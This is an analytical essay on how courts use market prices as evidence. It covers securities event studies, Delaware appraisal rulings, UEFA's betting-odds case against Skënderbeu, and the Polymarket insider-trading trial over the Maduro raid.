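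Investors who want to use the presumption must therefore prove that the false statement was public and material, that the shares traded in an efficient market, and that they bought or sold before the truth came out. But Halliburton also won companies the right to defeat the presumption before a court allows a class action, by showing that the statement had no effect on the price. The lower courts had let companies use such evidence at that stage only to argue that the market as a whole was inefficient. A judge could find that the market was efficient and that the false statement had not moved the price, and still have to let the class action go ahead, a kind of result Roberts called "bizarre". The Cammer factors are a substitute for evidence of what the price did, so a court should consider that evidence when it exists.

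The same argument would work against an event contract. Even if the exchange is busy and its prices are usually reliable, an opponent can show that this contract's price did not move when important news came out.

Investors often argue that if a share dropped 8% when the truth emerged, the lie must have inflated its price by that amount. In a later case about Goldman Sachs (2021), the Court thought this inference weak when the original statement was vague, such as a declaration of faith in the business model, and the later news was specific, such as a missed earnings target.

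### When the share price lost

Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have had to decide how much to trust market prices as measures of value. Shareholders who object to the price in a merger can ask the state's Court of Chancery for an appraisal. The judge then sets the "fair value" of their shares as part of a going concern, excluding any value that comes from the merger itself.

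In 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed two appraisals that had come out above the deal price. In *DFC*, about a payday lender, the trial judge had given the deal price only partial weight. In *Dell*, about the computer maker's buyout at $13.75 a share, the trial judge had ignored market evidence and used a forecast of future cash flows to reach $17.62. According to Morris James' *Court of Chancery Defends Aruba Networks Appraisal Decision*, both reversals reaffirmed that the price of an arm's-length deal reached after a thorough sale process is likely the best evidence of fair value.

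The Delaware Supreme Court's *Verition Partners Master Fund Ltd. v. Aruba Networks, Inc.* (2019) tested how far this trust in markets went. Hewlett-Packard (HP) bought the networking company Aruba for $24.67 a share in May 2015, after five other likely buyers had shown no interest. The investment fund Verition asked for $32.57 a share, according to McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies Prior Landmark Appraisal Rulings*.

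The trial judge had also decided *Dell*, and had just been reversed in that case. He considered three figures for Aruba and gave no weight to the one based on cash-flow forecasts. For the second, he subtracted synergies (the gains HP expected from combining the businesses) from the deal price, which left $18.20. But he thought this still included some value from the merger. A single owner can stop managers from wasting money more easily than scattered shareholders can, so a buyer might pay extra for control, and nobody had estimated how much. He instead used $17.13, the average price of Aruba's shares over the thirty days before news of the deal leaked, because that price included neither synergies nor the benefits of control.

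The Supreme Court unanimously rejected his method. Neither side had offered evidence of extra gains from control. HP itself had scattered shareholders, and its estimate of synergies would already have covered any costs it expected to cut. The Court also noted that the law requires the value on the date of the merger, whereas the average came from three to four months earlier. Aruba's shares rose on strong quarterly results released just after the averaging period ended.

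The Court also thought HP could judge Aruba's value better than the stock market could, because HP had seen confidential information and was about to spend its own money. Dechert's *Delaware Appraisal Litigation* (2019) likewise concludes that a share price in an efficient market remains important, but that a deal price may be better when the buyer has information the public lacks. The Court therefore awarded $19.10, the deal price less Aruba's own estimate of the synergies paid to its shareholders. Aruba had argued for the lower share price only after the judge wrote to both sides asking about it.

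Verition therefore received 22.6% less than it would have by accepting the merger, even though the court did not adopt the public market price as fair value. The company whose licence depends on a bill would face a similar problem. If a buyer had studied the seller's files and bought a comparable licence while the bill was pending, a court following *Aruba* would probably prefer that sale to a calculation from a 40-cent contract. It would also want the contract's price on the valuation date, not an average from the previous quarter.

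### A debt that may never fall due

Sometimes no comparable sale exists and the court has to work out the value from a probability. *In re Xonics Photochemical* (1988), a bankruptcy case in the federal appeals court in Chicago, depended on whether a company had been insolvent at an earlier date. The company had taken on liability for its affiliates' debts, which it would have to pay only if the affiliates did not. Counting those debts in full would have made it insolvent.

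Judge Richard Posner held that a court must discount a contingent debt by the probability that it will fall due. Otherwise, a bank that issued many guarantees would look bankrupt on the day it signed them, even though it expected to pay on very few. The same reasoning applies to an asset that depends on an uncertain event.

Suppose a company has guaranteed a $20 million loan that falls due only if a regulator refuses a merger. If the chance of refusal is 30%, the debt is valued at $6 million. An expert normally estimates that chance, but it could also come from the price of a prediction-market contract that pays $1 if the regulator refuses. With a bid of 28 cents and an ask of 34, the debt would be worth between $5.6 million and $6.8 million. That range might be precise enough to judge whether a company with $15 million to spare can cover the debt, but not a company with $6 million, because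 $6 million falls within the range.

In a solvency trial, an old stock price has one clear advantage over an expert's estimate, because the people who set the price did not know whether the debt would fall due. By the time of the trial everybody knows, and an expert may find it hard to set that knowledge aside when estimating how likely that outcome once seemed.

### How an event study works

Expert witnesses in securities cases usually measure the effect of news with an event study, a statistical test that isolates the part of a share's price movement that is specific to the company. The usual version has four steps.

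First, the expert picks the day on which the news came out. She then looks at roughly the previous 100 trading days to find out how the share normally moves with the market, using the equation

Expected return = α + β × market return

where α is the share's average daily drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. Next, she subtracts the expected return on the day of the news from the actual return, which leaves the excess return. Finally, she compares the excess return with the share's ordinary daily fluctuations, to see whether it could easily have happened by chance.

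Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2, and the share rises 4% on a day when the market rises 1%. The expected return is 1.2%, so the excess return is 2.8%. If the share's excess returns normally have a standard deviation of 1.5%, this one is 1.87 standard deviations from zero. An excess return at least that large, up or down, would occur on about 6% of ordinary days. Experts normally require 5% or less, so the result narrowly misses that threshold.

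A statistically insignificant change in a share's price does not show that the news had no effect, because the share's ordinary fluctuations can hide a real effect of 2% or so. Critics have long complained that courts treat such results as proof of innocence, and some judges agree. In a 2018 case against Fiat Chrysler, a judge held that a result at the 92% confidence level, short of the usual 95%, did not prove that the price had been unaffected.

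Other news released at the same time can also distort the test. If a company announces a lawsuit and a record profit on the same morning, the change in its share price shows only their combined effect. The *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages* by Allen, Brain and Lacerda (2025), part of a manual written for federal judges, lists the choice of model and the treatment of confounding news among the main points on which experts disagree.

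### Adding a probability to the event study

Even a well-executed event study can badly understate what an event is worth, because investors have usually anticipated part of it. If a drug is almost certain to be approved, its maker's shares will hardly move on the day of approval. *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011) argues that the results depend on the period the researcher examines, the probability assigned to the event beforehand, and whatever else happens during that period. A prediction market can supply that probability and show when it changed.

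Suppose a drug maker's share falls 3%, after allowing for the market, on a day when the contract on its main drug's approval falls from 60 cents to 30. An ordinary event study would attribute a 3% loss to the day's news. But the news removed only 30 percentage points of probability. If 30 points are worth 3%, then 100 points are worth

3% ÷ 0.30 = 10%.

A fall in the chance of approval from 100% to zero would therefore reduce the company's value by about 10%. If the share started the day at $100, it would be worth about $104 with the approval and $94 without it. A final refusal the next day would lower the share price from $97 to $94, and anyone looking only at that day would again put the value of approval at about 3%.

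The calculation can also help measure damages. If the company had hidden a regulator's letter that would have cut the chance of approval from 60% to 50%, investors would have overpaid by about 1%. Because traders did not know about the letter, the contract price would not reflect it, and an expert would still have to estimate the 50%.

Three things can go badly wrong with the 10% figure.

The contract price may be stale. If the last trade before the close was at 45 cents, and sellers had since cut their offers to 30 cents without finding a buyer, the measured change is 15 points and the approval seems to be worth 20%.

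The share price is noisy. With the same standard deviation of 1.5%, a 3% fall is consistent with a true effect between almost nothing and about 6%, so the approval could be worth anywhere from almost nothing to about 20%. An expert can estimate the relationship much more precisely by comparing the share's excess return with the change in the contract price every day for several months.

The news may affect the company in other ways. A report of dangerous side effects, for example, makes approval less likely but would also reduce sales if the drug were approved. Only part of the 3% is then a response to the change in probability, so dividing the whole 3% by 0.30 gives too high a figure.

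The best-known use of the method avoids this last problem by luck. On the day of the 2004 US presidential election, flawed exit polls suggested for some hours that John Kerry would win, until the vote count showed otherwise. The polls had nothing to do with the economy, so the same three economists could compare share prices with the price of the contract on George W. Bush's re-election as both moved. They found that investors expected higher share prices under Bush. A company's lawyer will rarely have an event so unrelated to other influences on share prices, but a surprise ruling or a leaked vote might come close.

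### Taking the test to new markets

Bishop and colleagues examined whether the Cammer factors can apply to crypto tokens. Because tokens trade around the clock on many exchanges, they have no single closing price, so the researchers used the volume-weighted average price across exchanges at 23:59 UTC. They also replaced the stock index with a cryptocurrency index.

They then ran 452 event studies, one for each announcement between 2017 and 2023 that Binance, Coinbase or Kraken, three of the largest exchanges, would list a token. On average, the token rose 15.3% more than expected on the day. If the announcements had no effect, about 23 of the results would have been statistically significant by chance, but 162 (36%) were. The share was 51% for Coinbase, 33% for Binance and 12% for Kraken, where the average gain disappeared within a month.

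These results are good evidence that token prices respond to news, but weaker evidence that the prices are right. A listing also brings in new buyers, who may push up the price whatever the token is worth, and a gain that disappears within a month is hard to call an accurate valuation of the news.

The study also proposes replacements for the other factors, including a minimum total value of $30 million and daily trading of at least $1 million. Of the 162 tokens that reacted significantly, 95 passed every test. Another 30 were too small or too thinly traded to pass, yet some of them moved a great deal. Because these counts leave out tokens that did not react, they are not evidence that tokens passing the tests are more likely to react. Bishop and colleagues offer the thresholds as starting points and call the approach "second-best", cheaper for courts than a rigorous test of each market.

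No court appears to have applied the Cammer factors to a prediction market. The table compares two hypothetical contracts, one with millions of dollars staked on the next Federal Reserve interest-rate decision and one with $15,000 staked on whether a small regional merger will close.

| Factor | Interest-rate contract | Small merger contract |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Easily met | Probably not met, with days between trades |
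| Analysts | Met, since many economists publish forecasts | Perhaps one local reporter |
| Market makers and arbitrageurs | Met, and traders can compare the price with interest-rate futures | Perhaps one firm quoting a wide spread |
| Form S-3 | No equivalent, but the sum staked is large | No equivalent, and the sum staked is tiny |
| Cause and effect | Testable within minutes of each jobs report | Too few trades to test |

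Some of the factors need adjusting for event contracts. A company has a fixed number of shares, but an exchange creates new event contracts whenever two traders disagree, so an expert would have to compare volume with the number of contracts outstanding. Size is also a less reliable guide to who is trading. Macey and Enriques observe that businesses still mostly hedge with options and futures because event markets are not liquid enough, so even a busy contract may lack the professional hedgers found in futures markets.

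The accuracy of event-contract prices is easier to test than that of share prices because event contracts settle. Nobody learns what a share was really worth on a given day, so courts rely on signs that its market was working, such as the number of analysts who followed the stock. An interest-rate contract settles within weeks, so an expert can check the track record of similar contracts, which tests the accuracy of the price far more directly.

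The small merger contract has no such history, so a party relying on its price would need the track record of other thinly traded merger contracts. The exchange's overall record would be a poor substitute, since on Kalshi it would mostly reflect the accuracy of sports contracts.

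## Betting odds as proof of match-fixing: Skënderbeu v UEFA

UEFA, European football's governing body, checks betting odds for unusual movements, much as researchers check share prices in an event study. In 2016 it used the results to keep the Albanian club KS Skënderbeu out of the Champions League. The club appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a tribunal in Lausanne that hears disputes from most international sports, where three arbitrators had to decide how much the odds proved.

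UEFA offered the odds as evidence that some bettors knew in advance what would happen on the pitch. The arbitrators therefore had to ask how the odds on an honest match behave, and whether anything other than a fix could explain why these odds behaved differently.

### How the detection system works

UEFA set up its Betting Fraud Detection System in 2009, and its main supplier is Sportradar, a Swiss sports-data company. According to Emilio García's *UEFA's betting fraud detection system*, it covers about 2,000 matches a season in UEFA's own competitions and about 30,000 in national leagues and cups. García was UEFA's head of disciplinary matters and its main counsel against Skënderbeu, so he is an interested party, though he quotes the award at length.

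The system follows the major European and Asian bookmakers in three markets: the match result (home win, draw or away win), the total number of goals, and the Asian handicap, in which one team starts with an imaginary lead or deficit to make the bet more even.

For each market, Sportradar works out calculated odds, which are its estimate of the true chance of each outcome without the effect of money bet. The system then compares them with the odds bookmakers are offering, both before and during the match.

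European bookmakers usually quote decimal odds. Odds of 4.00 return €4 for a €1 stake, so the implied probability is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. This figure is slightly too high because the bookmaker builds in a profit margin. When bettors stake a lot of money on one outcome, the bookmaker lowers the odds on it to limit its potential loss.

Before a match, the comparison is fairly simple. If the calculated odds on a home win are 2.00 (50%) and the actual odds fall from 1.95 to 1.50 (67%) in the two hours before kick-off, somebody is betting heavily on the home team.

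During a match, the calculated odds have to change by the minute. Sportradar keeps its formulas secret, but a textbook model shows the idea. Suppose goals arrive at random at an average of 2.7 per 90 minutes, or 0.03 a minute. The chance of at least one more goal in the next t minutes is then

1 − e^(−0.03t)

which shrinks as time runs out. The table sets this against invented odds from a suspicious match in which nobody scores during the period shown.

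| Minutes left | Calculated chance of another goal | Calculated odds | Actual odds | Chance implied by actual odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45% | 2.22 | 2.10 | 48% |
| 10 | 26% | 3.86 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 14% | 7.18 | 1.90 | 53% |

With 20 minutes left, the two sets of odds nearly agree. With five left, bettors are accepting less than twice their stake on a goal that ought to pay about seven times as much. People do not usually take such a bad price unless they think they have inside information.

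An alarm only flags the match for analysts, who look for an ordinary reason for the odds, such as a team's recent form, a change of players, an incident on the pitch or the state of the league table. If a team that is already safe from relegation rests its best players, for example, its odds should lengthen. If the analysts cannot explain the odds, they write a report with graphs of the market, facts about the match and their assessment.

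### Exclusion first, punishment later

UEFA's rules deal with match-fixing in two stages because of an embarrassment in 2006. Italian police uncovered a scheme to influence matches in the country's top division, and the Italian federation punished several clubs, including AC Milan. Milan still qualified for the Champions League, and UEFA decided that its rules gave it no adequate basis for excluding the club, which won the competition the following May.

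By then UEFA had changed its statutes. In the first stage it can now exclude a club for one season if it concludes that the club has been directly or indirectly involved in any activity aimed at arranging or influencing a match. CAS has treated this as an administrative step to protect the competition, so the club need not be at fault. The second stage is a disciplinary case, and the ban that follows has no maximum length.

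UEFA's rules require it to reach its conclusion to its "comfortable satisfaction", a standard that CAS panels also use in doping and corruption cases. It is higher than a balance of probabilities and lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and panels expect more convincing evidence for graver accusations. Nobody has attached a percentage to it. The usual justification is that match-fixers hide what they do, and a sports federation cannot search their homes or force witnesses to talk.

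The standard of proof makes it risky to rely on the Skënderbeu awards in other tribunals. CAS has held that neither it nor UEFA is bound by the rules of procedure and proof that apply in ordinary courts. A criminal court would require more proof, which prosecutors can often get, for example by linking particular trades to a particular person, as in the US case over bets on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

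### The 2016 award

By 2016 the system had produced more than 50 reports on Skënderbeu's matches, far more than on any other European club since 2010. They covered league and cup matches in Albania, European ties and friendlies against foreign teams. UEFA's Appeals Body excluded the club from the 2016/17 Champions League, and the club appealed to CAS.

Skënderbeu objected that the reports could not prove match-fixing by themselves or show who was responsible. It argued that the system was only an alarm and needed outside evidence to support it. UEFA wanted the panel to accept that the reports could be enough.

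The arbitrators were Manfred Nan, Massimo Coccia and José Juan Pintó Sala, and their award is dated 21 November 2016 in Football Legal's *CAS 2016/A/4650 Klubi Sportiv Skenderbeu v. UEFA* (2016). They examined only four of the flagged matches, all in European competitions between July and December 2015, against Crusaders, Dinamo Zagreb, Sporting and Lokomotiv Moscow. They excluded the Albanian matches to avoid prejudging a later disciplinary case, so the award does not rest on the total of more than 50 flagged matches.

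The panel first compared the system with the athlete blood passport, which anti-doping authorities use to detect doping without finding a drug. The passport records an athlete's blood values over months or years. If the values change in a way that is hard to explain, experts consider whether illness, altitude or doping is the most likely cause. The panel observed that in both systems, specialists interpret measurements before anyone concludes there was a violation.

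The comparison with the blood passport describes the steps fairly, but it makes the betting system look a little better than it should. Experts who first review a blood passport do not know the athlete's name, whereas Sportradar's analysts have to know which teams are playing so they can check whether the teams' form and circumstances explain the odds. An analyst who sees Skënderbeu's name on an alarm will probably remember the earlier ones.

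The panel then took the step that matters most for anyone relying on a price. If ordinary circumstances cannot explain the odds, it reasoned, it does not necessarily follow that match-fixing does. To find that a match was fixed, the numbers need support from "other, different and external elements pointing in the same direction". The panel found four:

- Players had done suspicious things on the pitch.
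- An opponent had voiced suspicions after a match.
- Skënderbeu tended to concede late goals once a tie was no longer competitive, with betting to match.
- The Hong Kong Jockey Club, a large Asian bookmaker, had withdrawn Skënderbeu from its live betting before the end of a game.

Some of these factors may not have been fully external to the betting. The reports of the players' behaviour and the opponent's complaint came from people watching the football. The bookmaker, however, was probably reacting to the same betting that had set off the alarm, and if so, its decision adds little. The late goals are in between, since the goals are facts about the match but identifying the pattern also requires the betting data.

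The panel gave particular weight to when the odds moved. In all four matches, the actual odds began to move well away from the calculated ones near the end, when it was already clear whether Skënderbeu would go through or go out. At that point, a club could sell a goal without hurting its chances in the competition. The panel called the pattern convincing evidence that Skënderbeu was "at least indirectly involved" in match-fixing, which was all the first stage required, and it dismissed the appeal.

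Elsewhere in the award, the panel described the system's data as valuable evidence that can support a finding of match-fixing, "particularly if corroborated by further evidence". "Particularly" suggests that corroboration is helpful but optional, whereas the passage on external elements requires it. A federation's lawyer will quote the more lenient passage and a club's lawyer the stricter one. The stricter passage is the better guide because the panel applied it to the four matches.

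### Why one alarm is not enough

The panel gave no figures for its view that an alarm needs supporting evidence, but a calculation with invented figures shows why it was right. Suppose 1 match in 200 is fixed, and the alarm sounds for 80% of fixed matches and 0.5% of honest ones. About 55% of alarms would then be for honest matches.

In a season of 32,000 matches, 160 are fixed and 31,840 are honest. The alarm picks up 128 of the fixed matches. It also sounds for about 159 honest ones, because 0.5% of a very large number is still a lot of matches. So of 287 alarms, 128 are right:

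128 ÷ 287 ≈ 45%.

One alarm raises the chance of a fix from 0.5% to about 45%, which is still less likely than not. The quickest way to repeat the calculation with other evidence is the odds form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a fix before the evidence by how many times more often the evidence turns up in fixed matches than in honest ones. Here the starting odds are 1 to 199 and the multiplier is 0.8 ÷ 0.005 = 160, so the odds become 160 to 199, or about 45%.

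The probability that a flagged match was fixed depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the alarm sounded for 2% of honest matches, that probability would be only 17%. At 0.1%, it would be 80%. It also depends on how common fixing is. In a league where 1 match in 20 is fixed, the same alarm would mean about an 89% chance of a fix, so the two sides would argue about whether to start from the rate of fixing in Europe or in Albania.

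García writes that the vast majority of clubs will never appear in a report. But if 0.5% of honest matches led to false reports, about 70% of honest clubs playing 40 matches a season would have at least one report after six seasons. If García is right, the false-alarm rate for finished reports must be much lower than 0.5%, presumably because analysts throw out many of the alarms. One report would then be stronger evidence than the example suggests.

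### What corroboration adds

Suppose a retired referee watches recordings of all 287 flagged matches, mixed with others so that she cannot tell which were flagged. She finds suspicious defending in 30% of fixed matches and 3% of honest ones. That leaves about 38 fixed matches and 5 honest ones, so a match that fails both tests has nearly a 90% chance of being fixed. Her test is much cruder than the alarm, but it helps so much because honest matches with strange odds are no more likely than other honest matches to have strange defending.

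If the expert knows that every match she reviews was flagged, she may start seeing mistakes everywhere. Suppose she then finds suspicious defending in 60% of the fixed matches and 30% of the honest ones. The chance that a match flagged by both the alarm and the expert was fixed falls to about 62%, although the federation can still cite both. A club's lawyer should therefore ask what the expert was told before she reviewed the video.

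A second alarm on the same match is strong further evidence only if the second system makes its mistakes on different matches from the first. If it did, and had the same error rates, its alarm would raise the chance that the match was fixed from 45% to over 99%. But if it read the same bookmakers' odds and compared them with similar calculated odds, it would flag the same honest matches, and the chance would stay at about 45%. Bookmakers watch each other's odds, so unusual prices at ten of them may come from one large bet with a single bookmaker.

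### When fifty alarms are not fifty pieces of evidence

Alarms on different matches are usually more informative than repeated alarms on the same match. If an honest club sets off the alarm once in 200 matches, it would need about 10,000 matches, or some two centuries of play, to collect 50 alarms, so bad luck is not a sensible explanation for Skënderbeu's record.

But an honest club could also set off repeated alarms for reasons other than luck, for example because the model has poor data on its league and keeps misjudging it. Suppose that, among 1,000 clubs, 10 fix matches and 5 are honest clubs that the model misjudges so often that they set off just as many alarms. Fifty alarms will pick out these 15 clubs from the other 985, but the chance that any one of the 15 is a fixer is 10 in 15, or 67%, and another fifty alarms would not change it.

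Skënderbeu's late goals could have a similar explanation. A weak team may stop defending once a tie is lost. Bettors who notice will back a late goal next time, which will push the odds below the calculated ones and set off the alarm even though nobody has been bribed. After a few such matches, the early alarms partly cause the later ones.

This objection has good answers. Bookmakers can also learn that a team concedes late, and they would lower their odds from the start of the match, before any rush of money. A team that merely gives up should also do so in matches that attract no unusual betting. A tribunal could ask the analysts to check both points, and a federation that had checked them would have a much stronger case than one that only counted its reports.

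### The ten-year ban

The Albanian football association's ethics committee had also punished the club, but CAS set those sanctions aside after a hearing in January 2018 because the association's rules gave it no proper legal basis for them. CAS stressed that the decision did not depend on any weakness in the evidence, and that the panel considered the detection system's reports a valuable tool for both detecting and punishing match-fixing.

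UEFA meanwhile moved to its second stage, and in 2018 it banned Skënderbeu from European competitions for ten seasons and fined it €1 million. This was the longest ban UEFA had imposed on a club for fixing linked to betting, according to AP's *Court upholds Albanian club's 10-year UEFA ban for fixing*. UEFA's investigation had also implicated the club's president and a former Albanian finance minister, and UEFA staff had received death threats.

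A new panel dismissed the club's appeal on 12 July 2019. Football Legal's *CAS 2018/A/5734 KS Skënderbeu v. UEFA* (2019) lists its members as José María Alonso Puig, Michael Beloff and Philippe Sands. This time the case covered Albanian matches as well as European ones. The panel was comfortably satisfied that the club was responsible for match-fixing, and considered the ban and the fine proportionate.

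The club had challenged the system itself and asked for the formulas, algorithms and database behind the calculated odds. The panel refused because the material was confidential, it belonged to Sportradar rather than UEFA, and a match-fixer who got hold of it might learn how to avoid detection. The panel also thought the material would not affect the outcome, since the mathematical part of the system could not prove a fix on its own.

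That last reason is the weak one. Evidence can be insufficient on its own and still provide much of the proof. In the calculation above, the alarm raises the chance of a fix from 0.5% to 45% before anyone watches the video. If the false-alarm rate were 2% instead of 0.5%, the same blind referee would bring the final figure to only about 67%, not nearly 90%. The club needed the formulas, or at least a test of them, to find out which rate was closer to the truth.

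The panel relied instead on an evaluation that Sportradar had commissioned from the economist David Forrest and a colleague, who had been given the access that the club was denied. The club complained that this was unfair, but it had declined repeated chances to call Forrest for questioning. That was probably a mistake, because he was the only available witness from outside Sportradar who had seen the mathematics and could have said how often the system was wrong.

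Together, the parties had asked to hear more than forty witnesses. Up to twenty people at Sportradar could work on a single report, and some of its employees had received death threats. The panel settled for the names and CVs of four people who had helped write the reports, and those four testified at the hearing.

### What the Swiss court decided

Skënderbeu appealed to the Swiss Federal Tribunal, Switzerland's highest court, which can set aside a CAS award only on narrow grounds. The court dismissed the appeal on 29 July 2020, in a judgment that CAS (2021) reprinted in its bulletin. On the formulas, the expert evaluation and the witnesses, it found essentially that the club was disputing how the arbitrators had weighed the evidence, which the court in principle does not review in an international arbitration.

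The court saw no contradiction in the panel's reasoning that the mathematics alone cannot prove a fix but the system as a whole, including the analysts, is reliable. It also upheld the two-stage procedure, because the first stage protects the competition and the second punishes the club. The club had also objected that the panel, without warning, compared the system with tax-detection software. According to Sportlegis' *No violation of ne bis in idem in a two-phase procedure* (2020), the court regarded the comparison as only a way to explain how the system works.

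UEFA announced that the court had confirmed its system to be "credible and reliable", but on that point the judges had only declined to reopen the arbitrators' findings. A lawyer should cite the CAS awards for the system's reliability, and the Swiss judgment only for the point that a panel may accept such evidence without disclosure of the formulas. Swissinfo's *Swiss court dismisses Albanian football defamation claim* reports that the Swiss court also dismissed a defamation claim over UEFA's report on the club, on the ground that UEFA had written it in good faith. That ruling does not establish that the report was accurate.

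### Whom the odds can implicate

Odds can suggest that a match was fixed, but they don't show whether the goalkeeper, the opposing team or the referee was paid. Skënderbeu argued that UEFA could not punish it without identifying a person who had broken the rules. The panel held that UEFA only had to establish that the culprits were among the club's own players, officials, members or supporters, rather than outsiders such as referees, even if nobody could name them. The Swiss court accepted this reading because a rule that required a name could rarely be enforced.

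The panel inferred that the culprits belonged to the club from the number of suspicious matches and from reports of its players' "errors". The number of alarms helps here to identify who was responsible, which is a separate question from whether the alarms were due to chance. Crusaders could have been responsible for one strange match against them, but strange matches against four opponents from four countries have Skënderbeu in common. The same reasoning would not be enough to convict a particular defender, because ten of his teammates were usually on the pitch too.

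A lawyer who suspects that someone traded on secret information in a prediction market could build a case in the same way, by showing that the price moved before the news, ruling out public explanations and finding supporting evidence outside the market. Calculating the expected odds would be the hard part. Sportradar can estimate the chance of a late goal from many thousands of earlier matches, but a contract on a merger or a court ruling has few comparable events. Without a good estimate of how the price should have moved, it is difficult to show that the actual movement was abnormal.

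## Trading records as proof of inside knowledge: the Maduro bets

The first insider-trading trial over a prediction market rests on records of the defendant's trades, not on an abnormal price. Prosecutors say that Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier, bought more than 436,000 contracts on the fall of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, shortly before American troops captured him. The price stayed low while he bought, and it mainly helps to show what the public did not yet know.

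Opening statements in Van Dyke's trial took place in Manhattan on 8 December 2026, and the judge, Margaret Garnett, expects it to finish by 18 December. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. There is no verdict yet, so the prosecutors' account of his conduct is still an allegation.

### The trades

The fullest public account is the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), which opened a civil suit on 23 April, the day prosecutors unsealed the criminal indictment. It alleges that Van Dyke, a master sergeant at Fort Bragg, helped plan the raid and signed a nondisclosure agreement on 8 December 2025. On 24 December he applied for an account on a licensed US exchange that listed contracts on Maduro, but he could not get one despite contacting customer support on three separate days. On 26 December he opened an account on Polymarket's international platform, using the name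 "Burdensome-Mix".

He then bought Yes on a contract that paid $1 if Maduro lost power, for any length of time, by 31 January 2026.

| Time of purchase (US Eastern) | Yes contracts |
|---|---|
| Evening of 30 December | about 14,600 |
| Evening of 1 January | 73,700 |
| Morning of 2 January | about 90,300 |
| 8:30 to 10:00 p.m. on 2 January | more than 250,000 |

He paid $32,538 in all, about 7.4 cents a contract. President Trump announced the capture at 4:21 a.m. on 3 January, more than six hours after the last purchase. The contract settled at Yes about three hours later, giving him a profit of more than $404,000. Smaller bets on three related contracts brought his total profit to $409,881, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*.

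The indictment has five counts. Three are under the Commodity Exchange Act, for using confidential government information for personal gain, stealing that information, and commodities fraud. The others are for wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and unlawfully transferring the proceeds.

### What the price is offered to prove

The government has to show that Van Dyke's information was material, which under the Act means that it "may affect or tend to affect" the price of a swap. The CFTC points out that after Trump's post, the contract rose from 37.5 cents to 95.5 in four minutes. The rise was so large and fast that an event study is hardly necessary to confirm that the news caused it.

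The price jump reflects the news at 4:21 that the raid had succeeded, not the information Van Dyke allegedly had. Prosecutors say he knew beforehand that the army was planning a raid, but governments sometimes cancel operations or carry them out badly. His lawyer, Mark Geragos, told the jury that nobody had yet given the order when Van Dyke placed his bets, according to ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro's capture* (2026).

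This answer makes the secret less valuable but still material. If the public had learned of the plan on 30 December and put the chance of success by the end of January at only 40%, the contract would have traded near 40 cents. The position would then have been worth about $174,000, over five times what he paid. At 15%, it would still have been worth twice the cost.

The government must also show that the information was not public. The low price helps, because few people would sell a contract for 7 cents if they knew it was about to pay a dollar. The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* reports that prosecutors have stressed that market prices at the time implied low probabilities for these events.

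Geragos argued for the defence at a hearing on 1 December that "all of this information was out there". In a share-trading case, a defendant who says the information was public would normally point to a price that had already moved. Van Dyke's lawyers instead have to argue that the clues were public and other traders ignored them. That is possible, because a price can fail to combine what different people know. But their argument requires the price to have reflected the news poorly, while the prosecution's requires only that it was roughly right.

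The prosecution doesn't need the price to be an accurate probability. Even on Manski's pessimistic assumptions, a price of 7.4 cents implies that traders' average belief was between 0.5% and 14%, far below the near-certainty of someone who knew a raid was coming. The price is therefore much easier to defend as evidence here than as a forecast.

The contract was still below 13 cents at 1:15 a.m. on 3 January but had reached 37.5 cents by the time Trump posted. Some traders had evidently learned something before the official announcement, perhaps from people in Caracas who could see or hear the raid. The price had also spiked briefly to about 22 cents at 10:42 p.m. the previous evening, which the complaint does not explain. These movements don't help Van Dyke much, since he had stopped buying by 10 p.m., but they would matter to a defendant who had bought at 2 a.m.

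### From a wallet to a person

The trade records answer different questions, namely who bought, when and how much. Polymarket's international platform settles its trades on Polygon, a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that many computers copy and anyone can read. The ledger identifies each account (called a wallet) by a long string of characters, with no name attached. Investigators therefore followed the money at both ends:

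1. On about 26 December, $35,000 went from Van Dyke's personal bank account to his account at a US cryptocurrency exchange, which he had held since 2017 and had not used all year.
2. Between 30 December and 2 January, four transfers went from there to deposit wallets linked to his Polymarket profile.
3. That profile's wallet bought the Venezuela contracts and never traded anything else.
4. On 3 and 4 January the winnings went back to the exchange account, and on 15 January $444,209 reached his bank.

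The Justice Department also says that most of the proceeds passed through a foreign cryptocurrency vault before reaching a new brokerage account. Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026) reports that Polymarket had itself identified the user and referred the matter to the department. On a licensed exchange such as Kalshi, which knows its customers' names, a prosecutor could skip most of this tracing.

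Before a jury sees such records, the government has to authenticate them. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the government says it is. Since 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) have let a qualified person certify in writing, instead of testifying, that a computer system produces accurate records or that a copy matches the original. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can certify their business records in a similar way.

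Blockchain records should be easy to authenticate. Each block of entries contains a mathematical fingerprint of the block before it, so altering an old trade would invalidate every later fingerprint, and the defence can check the government's copy against any other. However, the blockchain records completed trades but not Polymarket's order book. A witness can therefore use it to authenticate the price of the last trade but needs Polymarket's own data to prove the bid and the ask.

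Tying a wallet to a person is usually harder than proving the trade. In the 2024 trial of Roman Sterlingov, a federal judge in Washington admitted expert evidence from software that groups Bitcoin addresses likely to share an owner. The defence had objected that the software's error rate was unknown, much as Skënderbeu attacked Sportradar's formulas. The jury convicted Sterlingov of running a service that disguised the origin of coins. Van Dyke's prosecutors need less of this kind of inference, because the trail starts and ends at accounts in his own name.

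Someone else could in theory have used Van Dyke's wallet. Before the trial, his lawyers avoided conceding that he had made the trades, but Geragos's opening statement argued about what Van Dyke knew when he placed them, which makes it unlikely that someone else did.

### Whose secret it was

In ordinary insider trading, a director who buys shares just before good news cheats the shareholders who sell to him, because he owes them a duty. Van Dyke owed no such duty to the people who sold him Yes contracts on Polymarket, so prosecutors rely on misappropriation, the theory that a person commits fraud by secretly using information that belongs to someone who trusted him with it. Under that theory, the victim is the US government, the source of the information.

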